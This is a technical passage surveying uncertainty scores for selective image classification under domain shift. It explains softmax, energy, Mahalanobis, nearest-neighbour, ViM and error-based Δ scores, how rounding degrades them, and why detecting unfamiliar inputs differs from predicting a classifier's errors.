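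This depends on the strict definition. Heng and Soh use a looser one, which requires only that the inputs change while the set of classes stays the same. Under that definition, doctors at a new hospital could use the same classes but label identical scans differently, which would change q(x) and may change the best ordering.

The result also agrees with an earlier proof in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule orders inputs by their conditional risk, which is 1 − q(x) when every error carries the same loss. The proof holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, whether the user sets a penalty for declining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The paper defines a "proper uncertainty score" as one that is lower for x than for x′ whenever x has the lower risk. Such a score need not be a probability, but it can't give the same value to two inputs with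 different risks.

Neither result gives q(x) for an unseen domain. Heng and Soh prove that the largest softmax value is an optimal score if it equals q(x) at every input, and they derive two new distance-based scores from the lemma. But an engineer has to estimate all of these scores from training data.

### One score, two kinds of input

An estimated score can fail under strict covariate shift, even though the ideal ordering stays intact. The score reduces each input to one number, and inputs can share that number even when the classifier is much more likely to be right on some of them than on others.

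Suppose two groups of pictures receive the same score, but the network classifies 95% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second. In the training domains, 90% of the pictures with this score are from the first group, so accuracy at this score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. As with the easy and hard images earlier, only the mix changes in the new domain. The two groups are now equally common, so accuracy at the same score falls to 77.5%.

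A change in the mix of inputs can also reverse which of two scores has the higher accuracy. Suppose these pictures make up half of each domain, and the other half have a slightly higher score and an accuracy of 85% in both domains. When the region grows to include the second half, its accuracy in the training domains falls from 91.5% to 88.25%, as it should. In the new domain it rises from 77.5% to 81.25%, so a score that looks admissible on the training domains is not admissible there.

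Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this kind of failure with a ranking error. For a given coverage, it is the average of q(x) over the best inputs the system could have accepted, minus the average over those it did accept. At 50% coverage in the training domains, the best choice would be all the 95% pictures and a few of the 85% ones, which average 94%. The pictures the system accepts average 91.5%, so the ranking error is 2.5 percentage points. In the new domain, the best choice would average 90% and the accepted pictures average 77.5%, so the error grows to 12.5 points.

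Recalibration, which converts scores into estimated probabilities, does not fix this, because a strictly increasing conversion keeps the inputs in the same order. With labels from the new domain, it might correctly change the shared value to 77.5%, but both groups would still have the same score. Separating them requires a different score, based on information that distinguishes the groups. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the gap between actual and best possible accuracy widened as they corrupted photographs more severely, though factors other than ranking also contribute to this gap.

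### The error rate at a given score must carry over

A score has the carry-over property if, for every value t, inputs with score t have the same error rate in the new domain as in the training domains. The two groups violate this property.

P(wrong | score = t, new domain) = P(wrong | score = t, training domains)

A proper uncertainty score has this property under strict covariate shift because inputs with the same score have the same risk. Whether another score has it depends on how the mix of inputs at each score value changes.

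Carry-over is enough for admissibility if g also falls on the training domains. In that case g falls in the new domain too, and the derivative shows that accuracy inside the region must fall as the threshold rises, whatever the distribution of scores. Carry-over alone is not enough, as the three groups with accuracies of 95%, 60% and 70% showed.

Carry-over gives accuracy values as well as an order. If accuracy is at least 90% at every accepted score, accuracy inside the region is at least 90% for any mix of scores. A threshold chosen so that only average accuracy reaches 90% on the training domains does not guarantee this, because the new domain may have more inputs near the threshold, where accuracy is lower.

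Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, prove a version of this for models that predict a quantity instead of a class. They require the average squared error to fall in every subgroup of the population as the system declines more inputs. The model predicts the mean of the target given some representation of the input, and the score is the target's variance given that representation. They show that the requirement holds if the subgroup provides no further information about the target once the representation is known. The score then carries over to every subgroup, because inputs with a variance of t have an average squared error of t in each one.

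Shah and colleagues also construct a case where it fails. For nine tenths of a population, the targets become noisier as a certain variable increases, while for the remaining tenth they become less noisy. The variance estimated from everyone mostly reflects the majority, so as coverage shrinks, the system keeps the inputs that are noisiest for the minority, and the minority's error rises. If the score leaves that variable out, the error falls for both groups as coverage shrinks, though the overall error is slightly higher than with the variable included. This is not a covariate shift, since identical inputs have different noise in the two groups. But the same pattern appeared in real data on medical expenses, where declining more cases improved predictions for women and worsened them for men.

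A classifier's accuracy can fall as its confidence score rises. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. As they raised the confidence required for acceptance, average accuracy improved, but accuracy on the worst group fell. The network was wrong about most of this group before any predictions were rejected, and its more confident predictions for the group were wrong more often.

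They explain this through the margin, which is the network's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, requiring more confidence raises accuracy if the network is right at least half the time and lowers it otherwise. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, the odds of being right at confidence τ are

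g / (1 − g) = exp(2μτ)

With a mean of μ = 1, the network is right 84% of the time overall and 88% of the time at a confidence of 1. With μ = −0.5, it is right 31% of the time overall and 27% of the time at that confidence. A shift in the mean from 1 to −0.5 therefore raises the error rate at a confidence of 1 from 12% to 73%, and a stricter threshold then makes the accepted answers less accurate. A workable definition of "mild" would at least have to exclude such shifts. They can occur without an unfamiliar style, since the celebrity photographs in the worst group came from the same collection as the rest.

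Accuracy at a given score also fails to carry over when new classes appear. If the network is right about 90% of the inputs with a certain score, and bicycles, a new class, come to make up a tenth of those inputs, accuracy at that score drops to 81%. Müller and colleagues' requirement does not cover this case because it concerns only covariate shift.

An engineer can partly test for carry-over before deployment by comparing the training domains. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays. They call a classifier "invariant" if the true rate at each output is the same in all training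 domains. For two classes, they prove that a single conversion can turn an invariant classifier's outputs into probabilities that are correct in every training domain.

If the error rate at a given score differs between training domains, that is good evidence that it won't carry over to a new domain, but agreement between them is weaker evidence that it will. If the error rate at a certain score is 10% among photos, paintings and sketches alike, it is also 10% in any mixture of the three. Cartoons are not such a mixture, so expecting 10% there requires additional assumptions. In one simplified model with normally distributed features and a linear classifier, Wald and colleagues prove that agreement across the training domains extends to all domains if there are more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, which are features whose relation to the label varies between domains.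 Under that condition, the three training styles in PACS would be enough to rule out reliance on a single unstable feature, but two such features would require five training domains.

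## How the scores are computed

Researchers developed most of the common scores to detect inputs from outside the training distribution, and Müller and colleagues reuse nine of them as incompetence scores. All nine are post-hoc, so an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without changing it. Some use only the logits, some only the features, and some both. A few other scores also depend on which training examples the network got wrong.

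In the formulas below, h is the feature vector of an input and z_k is the logit of class k. The last layer computes each logit from a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

A higher score always means the label is more likely to be wrong, so some formulas have a minus sign that is not in the original papers.

### Four scores from the logits

Four scores need only the logits of the input itself, so the engineer has nothing to fit or store.

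- Maximum softmax probability: s = −max p_k
- Maximum logit: s = −max z_k
- Energy: s = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]
- Margin: s = −(largest logit − second-largest logit)

The maximum softmax probability is the standard baseline. Using it assumes that the network is right more often when its top probability is higher, even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

The maximum-logit and energy scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Subtracting ten from every logit of the cartoon dog raises its maximum-logit score from −4 to 6. Both scores assume that familiar inputs have larger logits. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because its loss depends only on the softmax output, which the subtraction leaves unchanged. Some evidence supports the assumption, though. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*,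 and others before them observed that images from the training distribution tend to have longer feature vectors than other images. If the constants b_k are zero, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles its logits.

Energy takes its name from a quantity in physics with the same formula. It is closely related to the maximum logit:

energy score = −max z_k + log p_max

Since p_max is at least 1/K, the two scores never differ by more than log K, which is 1.9 for seven classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Because of the last term, if two images have the same top logit, the one with the lower softmax probability gets the lower energy score and, oddly, counts as safer. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) give an energy of −4.07, while (4, 4, 0), a tie between two classes, gives −4.70.

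Liang, Peng and Sun proposed the margin score in 2024 under the name RLog. Apart from its sign, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest softmax probabilities. With two classes, it therefore ranks inputs exactly as the softmax does. With more classes, Heng and Soh show that its ranking is close to the best possible if the top softmax probability equals the true chance of being right and the third and later classes together have far less probability than the second.

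These scores can disagree about which of two images is safer, even with only three classes.

| Score | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (8, 7, 0) | Safer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.731 | first |
| Margin between top two logits | 3 | 1 | first |
| Largest logit | 4 | 8 | second |
| Energy | −4.07 | −8.31 | second |

The first image might be a faint sketch with weak signs of a dog and hardly any of another animal. The second might be a clear picture with strong signs of both a dog and a horse. The second image is ambiguous in Chow's terms, and softmax and margin measure ambiguity. Maximum logit and energy are better suited to novelty, and by that standard the first image is more doubtful. An engineer has reason to prefer softmax and margin when expecting confusion between known classes, and to consider maximum logit and energy when expecting new classes.

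Softmax and margin can also rank images differently. Engineers often divide all logits by a constant, called a temperature, to bring the softmax probabilities closer to the network's actual accuracy. This can change the softmax order of the images but not the margin order, because it divides every margin by the same constant. Suppose one image has a logit of 3 for dog and 0 for the other six classes, and another has 3 for dog, 1.5 for horse and −5 for the other five. Their top probabilities are 0.77 and 0.82, so the second looks safer. With a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.95, and the first looks safer. The first image has the larger margin at both temperatures.

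### Clipping unusual activations

ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li introduced in 2021, changes the features before computing the energy. It replaces every feature above a limit c with c itself:

h′_j = min(h_j, c)

s = −log Σ_k exp(w_k · h′ + b_k)

Unfamiliar images can have extremely high values in a few features, which raise the logits and make the image look safe. Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weights of (1, 0, 0.5) for dog and (0, 1, 0.2) for horse. An ordinary image with features (3, 1, 2) has logits of 4 and 1.4 and an energy of −4.07. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 1, 10) has logits of 6 and 3 and an energy of −6.05, so it looks safer. Limiting each feature to 3 doesn't change the ordinary image's score, but the unfamiliar image's features become (1, 1, 3) and its energy rises to −2.84, so it now looks less safe than the ordinary one.

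The only number to store is the limit, which engineers set at a percentile of the feature values on the training data. Sun, Guo and Li recommended the 90th percentile, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the 99th for the networks they tested in *ViM*. ReAct relies on the assumption that extreme values are a sign of unfamiliar inputs and that familiar inputs lose little when clipped. Whether this holds depends on the network. On the RepVGG architecture, Wang and colleagues found that ReAct separated known classes from new ones no better than chance.

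### Fitting a shape to the features

Logits contain only part of the information in the features. A network with 2,048 features and seven classes computes seven weighted sums, so the feature vector can move in at least 2,041 independent directions without changing any logit. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that used this to alter images drastically while the network's confidence in its labels stayed high. Scores based on logits alone cannot detect a change that leaves the logits the same, but feature-based scores can if the change affects the quantity they measure.

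The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class centre:

s = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of the training images in class k. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within the classes and how pairs of features vary together. The engineer computes μ_k and Σ from the training images and their labels. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a given distance count for more in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A point 3 units from μ_k scores 1 if it is displaced along the first feature and 36 if it is displaced along the second.

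The score assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under this assumption it measures something that the softmax leaves out. The squared distance to class k expands to

hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out when class probabilities are compared. The other two terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the same form as a logit. A softmax classifier can therefore represent these classes perfectly without measuring how far an input is from all of them. The Mahalanobis score keeps the first term.

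Real features fit this assumption poorly. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class and rejected normality at the 5% level. They also point out that inverting a large covariance matrix can be numerically unstable.

Distances in general have a further problem, which is that directions with no bearing on whether an input is unfamiliar can obscure those that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They computed the Mahalanobis score from only the main directions of variation in a mixture of known and new-class images, choosing the number of directions that worked best. On average, this raised by more than 10 percentage points the chance that a new-class image scored higher than a known one. But the best directions for one collection of new classes gave worse results on others, so an engineer can't select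 the best directions without data from the new domain.

A Gaussian mixture model, or GMM, is more flexible. It describes the training features as a weighted sum of M bell-shaped components, and its score is the negative log density:

s = −log[π_1 N(h; m_1, S_1) + … + π_M N(h; m_M, S_M)]

A fitting procedure chooses the weights π, the centres m and the covariances S that make the training features most probable. The components need not match the classes, and each can have its own shape. If all components have the same weight and covariance and only the nearest one contributes to the score, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to its centre, plus a constant.

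Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class requires much more data than estimating a shared one. PACS has 7,647 photos, paintings and sketches, or about 1,090 per class. With 2,048 features, a covariance matrix estimated from 1,090 images has no inverse, so the engineer would have to simplify it, for example by ignoring correlations between features. A shared matrix avoids this problem because it uses all 7,647 images.

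PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The engineer keeps the first D directions as the columns of a matrix U, along with the average feature vector m. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of h − m that those directions can't reproduce:

s = ‖(h − m) − UUᵀ(h − m)‖

This score assumes that familiar inputs lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. Computing it requires no class labels. But an input on that surface has a score of zero even if it is very far from any training image.

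### Distance to stored examples

Deep-KNN does without a fitted shape. The engineer stores the feature vectors of the training images, and the score is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest stored vector. Before measuring, the method divides every vector by its length:

s = k-th smallest value of ‖ h/‖h‖ − h_i/‖h_i‖ ‖ over the training images i

The division matters because familiar images tend to have long feature vectors, which can be far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose a stored dog has features (6, 8). A new dog with features (12, 16) is 10 units away, while a bicycle with features (1, 0) is only 9.4 units away and so is scored as more familiar. After division by length, the two dogs have identical features, and the bicycle is 0.89 units away. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a threshold that kept 95% of known images accepted about 38% of new-class images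 with the division and nearly all of them without it. But Deep-KNN loses the information in the feature vector's length, which maximum logit and energy rely on.

The distance to the k-th neighbour is also an estimate of density. If r is that distance, n the number of stored images, d the number of features and V the volume of a ball of radius 1, the estimated density is

k / (n · V · r^d)

A small r therefore means that many training images lie nearby. The estimate assumes no particular distribution, but it does assume that distances between features are meaningful. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with these density estimates, a threshold on r matches the best rule for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Their proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are sparse, and it doesn't cover whether the network's labels are right.

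With k = 1, a single stray training image can distort the score, as it can with the area of applicability. Using k = 50 reduces this risk, because an image then counts as close to the training data only if fifty training images are near it. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about a thousand training images in each of a thousand classes. Müller and colleagues used k = 1 because it worked slightly better on the training domains of PACS.

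Storage can be a burden, since a million vectors of 2,048 features take up about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors worked about as well as all of them if they reduced k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. Using fewer vectors also cut the time per image from about 10 milliseconds to 7, as fast as the softmax score.

### ViM turns a residual into an extra logit

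Virtual-logit Matching, or ViM, combines a feature-based score with the logits. It adds an imaginary class for unfamiliar inputs and computes how probable that class is. *In or Out?* (2023) summarises the assumption behind it. Meaningful features lie in a low-dimensional "principal space", while the features of unfamiliar inputs also have a part outside it. The calculation has six steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to a point o at which every logit is zero. With the weight vectors as the columns of W, this point is o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The logits then need no constants, since z_k = w_k · (h − o).
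2. Collect the shifted training features in a matrix X, one row per image, and find the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. They span the principal space. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others.
3. For each input, find the part of h − o that lies outside the principal space. Its length is the residual r(x).
4. Divide the average largest logit on the training images by their average residual. This gives a constant, a, that puts residuals on the same scale as logits.
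5. Multiply the residual by this constant to obtain the virtual logit, z_0 = a · r(x).
6. Append z_0 to the real logits and apply the softmax. The score is the probability of the imaginary class:

s = exp(z_0) / [exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The engineer computes the origin, the principal space and the constant *a* once, without using class labels, then computes the residual, the logits and the final probability for each input.

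Suppose the training images have an average largest logit of 6 and an average residual of 1.5, so a is 4. The cartoon dog has logits of 4, 2, 1 and four zeros. If its residual is 0.5, its virtual logit is 2 and its ViM score is 0.10. If its residual is 1.5, its virtual logit is 6 and its ViM score is 0.85. The seven real logits are the same in both cases, so the softmax, margin, maximum logit and energy scores are also the same.

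The ViM score looks like a probability, but it is not the chance that the input is unfamiliar or that the label is wrong. For example, a training image whose largest logit (6) and residual (1.5) are both average also has a virtual logit of 6. If its other logits are small, its ViM score is about one half.

Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs in the same order as a simple sum:

a · r(x) + energy score

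ViM is the energy score with a penalty for the part of the features outside the principal space. The ViM paper's results suggest that the penalty helps less when unfamiliar images have small residuals, as iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals did. ViM's residual is almost the same as the PCA reconstruction error. The main difference is that PCA measures from the average of the training features, while ViM measures from the point where the logits are zero.

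### Comparing the input with past errors

None of the scores so far uses information about where the network has made mistakes. Jiang, Kim, Guan and Gupta took a step in that direction with the Trust Score in 2018. It checks the network's label against the true labels of nearby training examples. With its ratio turned over so that higher means less safe, it is

s = (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class) / (distance to the nearest example of any other class)

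The engineer stores the training features with their true labels and can first remove outliers from each class. A score above 1 means the input lies closer to another class than to the one the network chose. The method relies on the nearest class in feature space usually being the correct one. According to Heng and Soh, it has proved ineffective on high-dimensional images.

Heng and Soh's own scores use the network's errors directly. The engineer runs the trained network on the labelled training images and divides them into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong. Δ-MDS computes class centres and a shared covariance matrix for each group, and takes the difference between two Mahalanobis scores:

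s = min_k (h − μ_k^c)ᵀ (Σ^c)⁻¹ (h − μ_k^c) − min_k (h − μ_k^w)ᵀ (Σ^w)⁻¹ (h − μ_k^w)

The letters c and w stand for correct and wrong. Δ-KNN compares distances to individual examples instead. If u_i is the distance to the i-th nearest correctly classified example and v_i the distance to the i-th nearest wrongly classified one, then

s = (1/k) Σ log u_i − (1/k) Σ log v_i

with both sums running over the k nearest examples. Heng and Soh used k = 25.

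Both formulas estimate the density ratio p_c/p_w, which gives the best possible ordering. The Δ-MDS estimate is exact if the features of correct and wrong examples each follow a normal distribution. With several classes it is only approximate, because the proof treats each group as a single normal distribution while the formula uses the nearest of K class centres. Δ-KNN doesn't assume a particular distribution. Substituting the nearest-neighbour density estimate for p_c and p_w shows that log u_k − log v_k falls as the estimated ratio rises, but the estimate is reliable only with many examples in both groups.

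A small two-dimensional example shows how these scores differ from the earlier ones. Five stored examples lie on a horizontal line. Two dogs at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and two horses at (6, 0) and (7, 0) are labelled correctly, but a horse at (3, 0) is mislabelled "dog". The network classifies inputs to the left of 3.5 as dogs and those to the right as horses. The table gives the scores of four new inputs, with k = 1, no division by length, and one principal direction for PCA.

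| New input | Network's label | PCA error | Nearest-neighbour distance | Trust Score, inverted | Δ-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | dog | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | −1.15 |
| (3, 1) | dog | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.80 |
| (4, 0) | horse | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| (0, 20) | dog | 20 | 20 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The first three inputs are equally close to a stored example, so their nearest-neighbour distance is the same. The Trust Score and Δ-KNN both rate (3, 1) as the most doubtful input, because the example next to it is a horse that the network mistook for a dog. The two scores disagree about (4, 0), which is next to the same horse. The network labels this input "horse", so its Trust Score is low. Δ-KNN doesn't depend on the new label, so it is high near any past error.

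The last input shows a weakness of Δ-KNN under domain shift. It is twenty units from any training data, but it is about equally far from correct and wrong examples, so the two distances nearly cancel. Δ-KNN therefore gives it a safer score than both inputs close to the mislabelled horse. The same could happen with a cartoon unlike any training image. PCA also has a weakness in this example, since an input at (100, 0) would have a reconstruction error of zero.

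Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN also need examples that the classifier gets wrong. A network that has memorised its training set makes hardly any errors on it. If it classified 99.9% of the 7,647 training images in PACS correctly, it would make only eight errors, too few for k = 25 and barely one per class. An engineer could use held-out images instead, but would have fewer examples. When Heng and Soh reduced the ImageNet examples to 0.1%, or about one per class, they could no longer compute Δ-MDS, although Δ-KNN still worked.

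Heng and Soh also add a logit-based score to each of their distance scores:

s = s_Δ + λ · s_logit

The constant λ keeps one part from overwhelming the other. They recommend choosing it to balance the typical sizes of the two, much as ViM's constant a does, and their values ranged from 0.05 to 10,000 depending on the scores and the network. If both parts are logarithms of density ratios, adding them multiplies the ratios, with the second raised to the power λ. The sum gives the best ordering only if the true ratio has that form. With λ = 1, it would if the two scores used independent evidence about whether the label is right. Scores computed from the same features are unlikely to be fully independent, so the support for adding them is mainly experimental.

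### What the engineer has to keep

Storage requirements depend on the network and the amount of training data. The following table assumes 2,048 features, seven classes and all 7,647 training images in PACS, with 1,000 principal directions for PCA and ViM.

| Score | What the engineer stores | Labels needed for fitting | Approximate count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, logit, energy, margin | nothing | no | 0 |
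| ReAct | clipping limit | no | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | class centres, one inverse covariance matrix | yes | 4.2 million |
| GMM with seven full covariances | weights, centres, covariance matrices | no | 29 million |
| PCA | average, principal directions | no | 2 million |
| ViM | origin, principal directions, scaling constant | no | 2 million |
| Deep-KNN | all feature vectors | no | 16 million |
| Trust Score | all feature vectors and their classes | yes | 16 million |
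| Δ-MDS | two sets of centres, two inverse covariance matrices | yes | 8.4 million |
| Δ-KNN | all feature vectors, marked correct or wrong | yes | 16 million |

For a data set this small, storing every example takes less space than storing a full mixture model. With enough data the mixture model takes less, because the storage needed for Deep-KNN, the Trust Score and Δ-KNN grows with the number of images, while the storage for the fitted shapes does not. Müller and colleagues limited the data for fitting to 50,000 images, which affected only the largest of their six data sets.

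### When confident predictions all round to one

Rounding can make the maximum softmax probability look much worse as a score than it is. Computers usually store a network's output as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so they round the top probability to exactly 1 when it is close enough. With two classes, this happens once the margin between the logits exceeds about 17. For example, a margin of 18 corresponds to an error probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, and a margin of 30 to about 1 in 10 trillion, but images with these margins both get a softmax of 1, so the score can't rank them. The limit is a margin of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

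In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the softmax score got worse. Returning to 32 bits did not fully solve it. The effect was small for their convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, but large for a vision transformer, a newer type that was more accurate and more confident.

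| Network and test images | Share affected by rounding, 32-bit | AURC × 1,000, 32-bit | AURC × 1,000, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 52.6% | 4.56 | 1.89 |

The transformer's labels are the same at either precision, and 98.8% of them are correct on CIFAR-10. Only the order of the images changes, yet AURC is nearly four times as high at 32 bits as at 64. The Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 1.48 on the same test, so it would do better than the softmax at 32 bits and worse at 64.

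Rounding also limits which competence regions are possible. A threshold can't separate images with identical scores. If four fifths of the images have a softmax of exactly 1, the smallest non-empty region has a coverage of about 80%. A user then can't set a threshold that accepts only the safest half, and every non-empty region includes any confident errors among the tied images.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature. The conversion is safer for ranking, since a temperature can change the order when there are more than two classes. It has to come before the softmax, because converting the rounded probabilities afterwards can't restore the lost differences. Another solution is to add up the probabilities of all the other classes instead of subtracting the top one from 1. Computers can represent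 numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one, so 32 bits are enough to distinguish 1.5 in 100 million from 1 in 10 trillion. The margin, maximum logit and energy avoid the problem because they don't map the logits to the range from 0 to 1.

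## Are unfamiliar inputs the ones a classifier gets wrong?

When Müller and colleagues use these scores to mark out a competence region, they treat familiarity with an input as equivalent to competence. This assumes both that a classifier tends to mislabel unfamiliar inputs and that it tends to label familiar ones correctly.

A competence region based on familiarity assumes that a classifier tends to label familiar inputs correctly and unfamiliar ones incorrectly. Either assumption can fail without the other. If the classifier handles many unfamiliar inputs well, the region excludes correct labels, which reduces coverage. If it mislabels many familiar inputs, the region includes those errors.

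### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

Experiments usually measure both abilities with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For detecting a shift, the AUROC is the probability that a random shifted input has a higher score than a random familiar one. For predicting errors, it is the probability that a random misclassified input has a higher score than a random correctly classified one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

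A score can do very well at one task and badly at the other. Take 100 familiar pictures, of which a network labels 90 correctly, and 100 shifted ones. A score that is 0 for every familiar picture and 1 for every shifted one has a shift AUROC of 1. Its error AUROC depends on how the labels are distributed:

error AUROC = ½ + ½ · (share of wrong labels that are on shifted pictures − share of correct labels that are on shifted pictures)

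| Correct labels among the 100 shifted pictures | Share of wrong labels on shifted pictures | Share of correct labels on shifted pictures | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 85 | 60% | 49% | 0.56 |
| 40 | 86% | 31% | 0.77 |

Even a perfect shift detector doesn't help predict errors if the shift leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. It becomes useful only as accuracy on the shifted pictures falls.

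The error AUROC is the appropriate measure for a competence region. *TrustLoRA* (2025) formulates the task as failure detection, in which the system should accept known-class inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject both inputs from new classes and known-class inputs that the classifier gets wrong after a covariate shift. The classifier mislabels every input from a new class, so detecting that kind of shift also predicts the error. After a covariate shift, the classifier may still label some inputs correctly, so detecting the shift does not necessarily predict an error.

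### Familiar features, wrong label

The evidence against the premise that familiar inputs get correct labels comes mainly from Li and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of its test images correctly. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could tell pictures of dogs from the known classes, and it had an AUROC of 0.537. The dogs' features lay almost entirely among those of the cats, much like the earlier example of a wolf that a network maps to a dog's features.

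Confidence scores can fail in the same way. In another of their experiments, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

Networks with two or three classes are prone to this failure, so the results on ImageNet matter more. Li and colleagues paired four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes with three collections of images from other classes. For each pair, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that received the features of known-class and new-class images, labeled as known or new. Real detectors don't have those labels. They reason that if the oracle can't separate the two groups on held-out images, no score computed from those features can. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from ImageNet's larger parent set, the oracle's error was substantial, and larger models reduced it only slowly. Even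 with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was more than 5%.

Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the feature space and a more flexible one might do better. But the oracle had labelled examples of the same new classes it was tested on, which gave it a large advantage over any score fitted to the training domains.

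The oracle's error comes from overlap between the features of the two groups. A second source of error is the irrelevant feature directions described earlier, which differ between collections of new classes. For the vision transformers, these directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. ViM and a variant of the Mahalanobis score try to discount such directions using only training data, but they gave the transformers little or no improvement.

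The result for dogs applies to competence regions, since the network mislabels all of them and a region based on the Mahalanobis score would accept most. The oracle experiment also applies to new classes, because the network mislabels every input from them. It doesn't show how well errors on known classes could be predicted at best, because the oracle was trained to separate known classes from new ones without information about which labels were right. The problem of irrelevant directions also applies in principle, since an engineer without data from the new domain doesn't know which directions are associated with errors there.

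Other parts of the criticism weaken or even reverse when the aim is to predict errors. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and networks are much less confident about these than about the rest. Confidence scores therefore separate them poorly from ImageNet-OOD images, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a fault in a shift detector, since the photographs come from the training distribution, but low confidence is reasonable for a competence region because the network may well name a different object from the one in the official label.

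Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When they set a confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a data set built from image captions. They count this as a failure to detect the shift. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if BART labels it wrongly, and a detection rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

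### Unfamiliar features, correct label

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared the two tasks directly on medical images. They sorted skin photographs by whether they contained a ruler, and breast ultrasound images by whether they contained written annotations. They trained networks on images without these artefacts, then tested them on held-out images of the same kind and on 478 images with artefacts. A ruler has no bearing on whether a mole is dangerous, so this is a covariate shift.

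They tested 16 scores. The table compares the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five training runs.

| Images and network | Softmax, shift AUROC | Softmax, error AUROC | Mahalanobis, shift AUROC | Mahalanobis, error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
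| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis score is clearly better than the softmax at finding artefacts and worse at finding errors. On the ultrasound images, it predicts errors barely better than chance. The difference is smaller on the skin images, and with ResNet18 it is only 0.02. The softmax does not predict errors well either. Its error AUROC is 0.62 to 0.66, so it ranks many errors below correct labels.

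Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the Mahalanobis score from an early layer, which favours it at detecting shifts because rulers are easiest to detect there. Müller and colleagues use the second-to-last layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas say the score predicted errors poorly at every layer they tried, but they don't give the figures.

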